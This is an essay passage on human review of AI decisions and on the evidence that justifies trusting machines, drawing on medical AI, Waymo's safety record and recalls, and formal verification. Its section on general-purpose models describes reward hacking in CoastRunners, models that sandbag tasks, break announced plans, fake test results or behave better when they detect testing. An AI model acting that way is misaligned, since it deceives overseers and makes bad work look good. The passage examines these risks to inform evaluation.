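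Participants also rated the technician's expertise higher when the AI monitored him automatically (5.71 out of 7) than when he asked it for help (4.99) or used a reference book (4.61). A few comments suggested that asking for help made him look unsure. Looking less expert could discourage a professional from asking for a check that would protect the patient.

In this study the AI reviewed the human, the reverse of what most people mean by human oversight. This arrangement may be safer if the AI is better at noticing errors, and it still gives the patient a person to talk to. But it protects the patient only as long as the AI is better, and the participants never saw it make a mistake.

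### Rules that require a reviewer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green, uses evidence of this sort to argue against rules that require human oversight. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm, assure the public that an official reviews every decision, and blame the official when something goes wrong.

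European law is open to the first criticism, since it requires that overseers of high-risk AI systems be able to guard against relying on them too much. A manufacturer can warn a radiologist about automation bias, but she can't tell from the warning which of the day's 100 scans the program got wrong.

Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to review and approve this justification before the agency goes ahead. The burden of proof should fall on the agency because it chooses the program and controls the reviewers' working conditions. But this doesn't mean an agency should remove its reviewers while it gathers the evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that removing reviewers would do harm if the program performs worse than they do.

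Defenders of human review can also point out that average accuracy is a poor guide to rare breakdowns, when someone has to notice that the machine has gone wrong. Suppose a program that is normally right 99% of the time receives a faulty update and becomes right only half the time. A reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and overturns 5% of correct answers would raise its accuracy from 50% to 67.5%. On a normal day, though, she would lower it from 99% to 94.45%. The program would have to be broken on more than about one day in five for her to improve accuracy overall.

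This is a reason to have someone watch for breakdowns, but not to have her second-guess every decision. A pharmacist who notices that the program has prescribed the same rare drug to six patients in one morning can stop the program and call for an investigation. Until she sees such a pattern, she can leave alone the prescriptions she has no particular reason to doubt.

Reviewers of individual decisions are most likely to help when they have independent information, enough time and the authority to act on what they find. Tumour boards have independent information when they overrule a program because of an illness missing from its data. Petrov also had independent information, and he had the authority to call the alarm false, but he had only minutes to decide. A doctor lacks all three if she sees only the program's own summary, has two minutes per patient and must justify every disagreement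 to her manager.

Even these conditions don't guarantee success. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a second navigation system, more than a day to check it and full authority to change course, but no routine made them check. The NTSB recommended that the cruise line ensure its officers use more than one source to establish a ship's position and report any failure to see an expected buoy.

A hospital could adopt a similar routine for the woman with colon cancer. Her oncologist could ask about her other illnesses, past reactions to drugs and what she most wants to avoid before he sees the program's choice. He could then check whether the program had used that information. If its data didn't show that she was a violinist, he would have a good reason to question a drug that might numb her fingers. But he should be slow to overrule a program that had all the information he did just because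 he would have chosen differently.

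## What evidence makes trust in a machine warranted

An oncologist who seldom overrules a program needs good reasons to think it is right in cases he can't judge. Those reasons may come from its past results, knowledge of how it works or evidence about its aims. These correspond to Lee and See's categories of performance, process and purpose. If he can check the program's answers directly, he hardly needs to trust it.

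### How long a clean record has to be

A program could choose treatments for 300 patients without making a fatal mistake and still be dangerous. If it made a fatal mistake for one patient in 200 on average, it would have about a 22% chance of making none in 300 patients.

If a system has had no failures in n independent cases, statisticians can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 cases, that limit is about 1%.

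If a program's failure rate is p, its chance of handling n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. A program that fails once in 10,000 cases would therefore have about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a failure, so a clean run of that length gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is lower than one in 10,000. A single failure raises the number of cases needed for the same confidence by more than half.

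| To show a failure rate below | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 475 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,500 |

Tests of medical AI can fall far short of these numbers. Almeida and colleagues used 72 real breast cancer cases. Even if a system had made no dangerous recommendations in those cases, its true rate could be as high as 4%. A hospital that treats 1,000 such patients a year would need 30 years to collect 30,000 cases.

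The rule also holds only if the cases are independent and somebody notices every failure. Ten scans of the same tumour are not ten independent cases, because a program that misreads one will probably misread the others. And if a patient dies after the program chooses the wrong drug, her doctors may blame the cancer and not record a failure.

### Driverless cars on city streets

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has an unusually long record of a machine doing dangerous work. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

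| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human figures come from police reports, and Waymo weights them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because US road safety officials estimate that police never hear about 32% of them. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault.

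Independent researchers have also found a large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than human drivers, according to WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

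The human drivers in Waymo's comparison include people who were drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't readily compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles such drivers travel. A careful driver therefore can't be sure she would be 82% safer in a Waymo than in her own car. But she would probably be safer in the Waymo than with an average driver.

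The record on deaths is much weaker. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was below 1.2 per 100 million. One death would raise that distance to nearly 400 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths, and it counts them together with serious injuries. Its percentages imply about three crashes in that combined category, where human drivers would have had about 58.

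Waymo has also used simulation to study fatal crashes. Its researchers reconstructed crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation can provide evidence about rare events without waiting for people to die, but only if the simulated car and traffic behave as real ones would.

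### When conditions or software change

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticised the data for covering only urban roads that Waymo had already mapped.

In April and May, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Seven cars did so on 18 May alone, by driving between traffic cones, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

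The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the company's driverless cars there an "imminent hazard", as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other cities.

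*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, but by the end of the month its only remedy was to keep them off freeways. The second recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that this recall followed a collision and that Waymo had already corrected the software.

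Waymo says that the 11 closed-lane incidents caused no collisions and that nobody was hurt, but so few incidents are weak evidence of safety. Even if they were independent, the chance of injury in each could have been as high as 24%. They probably weren't independent, because Waymo's cars run similar software and can make the same mistake at the same place, as they did on 18 May.

None of this contradicts the 82% figure. A passenger crossing Phoenix on ordinary streets has good evidence that a Waymo is safer than the average driver, but she can learn little from it about how the car would handle a freeway with closed lanes. Heavy rain can also create conditions that a car's record doesn't cover. NHTSA (2026) describes a recall of Waymo cars whose software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads.

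A record can also fail to carry over when the roads stay the same but the software changes. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses, which had not caused this problem before. But NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), another of Waymo's notices, explains that a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus as if it were blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Earlier releases didn't have this fault, so the millions of miles driven with them could not have revealed it.

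Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them by release would leave too few for reliable statistics. A new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it was safer than human drivers on that measure. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so this might take only weeks.

Pooled results are still useful evidence about the people who test and release the software. Each version comes out of a similar process, so if earlier versions were safe, the next one probably will be too. The school bus fault shows that the process can let mistakes through. Waymo recorded the first incident on 22 September and began installing a correction about six weeks later, on 5 November.

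Changes in programs and treatments are harder to deal with in cancer care because results arrive slowly. A hospital that wants to know how many patients survive for five years after a program chooses their treatment has to wait five years. By then it will probably be using a different version of the program, and doctors will have new drugs. A patient who hears that the program's patients live longer should ask which version chose those patients' treatment and what has changed since.

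### Opening the black box or leaving it shut

Knowledge of how a program works could help fill such gaps. Durán and Pozzi compare two ways of justifying belief in an AI system's output. Transparency justifies it by showing how the system produced the output. Computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek first proposed in 2018 for computer simulations, justifies it through signs that the system is reliable, even if people cannot see inside it.

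The philosopher Kathleen Creel writes that transparency might reveal three different things about an algorithm, namely how it works as a whole, how the code implements it, and what happened in a particular run. Nobody can follow everything that happens inside a large neural network, so researchers usually look for something more limited, such as how much the output changes when they change one input at a time.

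Durán and Pozzi describe a program that classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains. This was surprising because only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. Someone might have suspected the program of discriminating by nationality. An analysis of its inputs showed that his marital status, family relationships and education had influenced the classification most.

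Durán and Pozzi raise two objections to transparency. First, the explanation usually comes from another program, which may be wrong or may favour the company that supplied it. If a third program is used to check that one, it will need checking too. Second, people can know how a program reached an answer without knowing whether the answer is correct. A program might classify a mole as melanoma because it is asymmetrical and wider than 6 millimetres, but a doctor would still need other evidence that moles like this are usually cancerous.

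Computational reliabilism is an account of that other evidence. Durán and Pozzi group its indicators under three headings. The first is a system's technical performance, including the quality of the data and the methods used to test it. The second is how well the system incorporates established science. The third is whether its results have survived scrutiny by other researchers, regulators and the public.

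Experts can scrutinize a machine's recommendation without understanding how the machine reached it. For example, BenevolentAI's system identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and BenevolentAI's team then advised caution for those patients. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it reduced pain.

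Computational reliabilism counts a system as reliable if it gives scientifically valid results more often than not. That standard is far too low for choosing cancer drugs, where being wrong in 40% of cases would be a disaster. A hospital has to set a stricter standard and collect enough cases to show that the program meets it, so the rule of three applies here too. Durán and Pozzi also worry about what they call the "tyranny of the few". If a hospital has only two or three indicators of reliability, each has a large influence on its judgement, and a missing one might have changed that judgement.

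The two approaches seem suited to different questions. Indicators of reliability are better for deciding whether a hospital should use a program at all. Knowledge of how the program works is more useful when a patient differs from those in its record, or when someone has to find out why the program failed. Waymo's engineers, for example, could not have learned from crash counts that their cars' software classified the cars as blocking the school buses.

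Even a convincing explanation can be incomplete. In November 2026, federal officials opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's correction had worked. Claims Journal reported that most of the school bus violations they were examining happened after the company said it had installed the correction.

### Answers that can be checked

Some answers need no support from a track record or an explanation because they can be checked directly. A completed sudoku is easy to check, so the solver's skill and honesty don't matter. The same can be true of a mathematical proof if it is written in a language that a computer can check step by step.

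Programmers can use such proofs to show that software does what it should. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers published a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The work took about 20 person-years, which would be far too expensive for most software. AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs, which could make such work much cheaper.

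People can accept a proof written by an AI model without knowing whether the model is careful, honest or even competent, because a checking program will reject the proof if any step contains an error. They do have to trust the checking program, but it can be much simpler than an AI model, and it does the same job for every proof.

People who rely on a proof have to check what it covers. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel assumes that the hardware works correctly, so it offers no protection against a faulty chip. And if a specification leaves out something a user cares about, even a flawless proof may not help her.

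Most high-stakes decisions can't be checked in this way. No one can write down in advance exactly what makes a cancer treatment right for a particular woman, partly because it depends on what she is willing to endure. The result also comes too late to guide her choice, and if she takes one drug and dies after two years, nobody can find out how long she would have lived on another. A judge who denies bail never learns whether the defendant would have returned to court.

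People may still be able to check parts of a decision. A simple program can confirm that a dose is within safe limits and that the patient has no recorded allergy to the drug. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan is cancer. The hospital then has to trust the treatment program only with the rest, such as its prediction that one drug will extend the patient's life more than another, though that may be the most important part of the decision.

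### What a general-purpose model is trying to do

A program that only reads scans has a narrow task, and a hospital can test it on thousands of scans. People might ask a general-purpose AI model to read a scan, advise a dying patient and write software. No record of its past performance can cover everything they will ask it to do, so they need to know something about its aims to predict how it will behave in new situations.

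Some developers publish a description of how they want their model to act and why, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. This gives users a standard to hold the company to, which patients lacked at the hospital that hid its program's purpose. But training may produce a model that acts differently, so the document alone does not show how the model behaves.

In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners by rewarding it for scoring points. The developers wanted it to win races, but it learned to go round in circles, hitting targets that earned points. It outscored human players without finishing the course.

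Anyone who saw only the program's score would have thought it was good at racing. A score measures what a program did under certain conditions. To predict what it will do under other conditions, we need to know why it behaved as it did.

A general-purpose model could mislead people less obviously, by doing worse work on tasks that conflict with values it picked up in training, without reporting it. A hospital that had tested such a model on routine treatment plans couldn't assume it would do equally well on a plan to withdraw treatment from a dying patient. If that plan was poor, the hospital might wrongly conclude that the model lacked ability.

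Researchers can also give models an incentive to misbehave and count how often they do. Shi and colleagues tested models in games where a model could gain by going back on a plan it had announced, and the models did so in more than half of the scenarios. A similar test could give an AI agent the chance to cheat at its task.

Cheating is worse than an ordinary error because it makes bad work look good. If an agent is supposed to test a hospital's software and fakes the results instead, the hospital will see a perfect score. If two models do equally well on tests of ability but one cheats far more often when given the chance, the hospital has good reason to choose the other.

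Such tests can't show how often a model will cheat in ordinary use, because that depends on how often it has the opportunity. A model might also behave better if it can tell it is being tested. A low rate of cheating doesn't rule out other kinds of misconduct, such as quietly doing worse work on some tasks.

### What we know about human professionals

Patients usually have much less evidence of this kind about their doctors. Nobody tests an oncologist with staged temptations or secretly compares his work on cases he approves of with his work on cases he doesn't. His brain is also a black box, and the reasons he gives for a decision may not be the real ones.

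A surgeon's personal record is short. If a surgeon has performed an operation 300 times without a death, the rule of three shows only that the risk of death is probably below 1%. Human records also have gaps, such as the injury crashes that drivers never report to the police.

People rely heavily on qualifications. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients had no obvious reason to doubt her, and her colleagues and employers did not expose her in that time.

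Patients know things about a doctor that they don't know about an AI model. He grew up among other people and has much the same fears and attachments. He could lose his licence, his income and his friends' respect. If he has been kind and careful with hundreds of patients, they have reason to think, from their experience of other people, that he will probably be kind and careful with the next one, even if her illness is unusual. People have only a few years' experience with AI models, and a new model can behave differently from the one before it.

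Researchers can test one copy of an AI model thousands of times and apply the results to every other copy of the same version, which no medical school can do with its graduates. But a fault in the model will also be in every copy. A careless oncologist harms his own patients, whereas a fault in a program that 500 hospitals use could harm patients in all of them before anyone notices. So it is reasonable to require stronger evidence for the program than for the oncologist, even if the program makes fewer mistakes on average.
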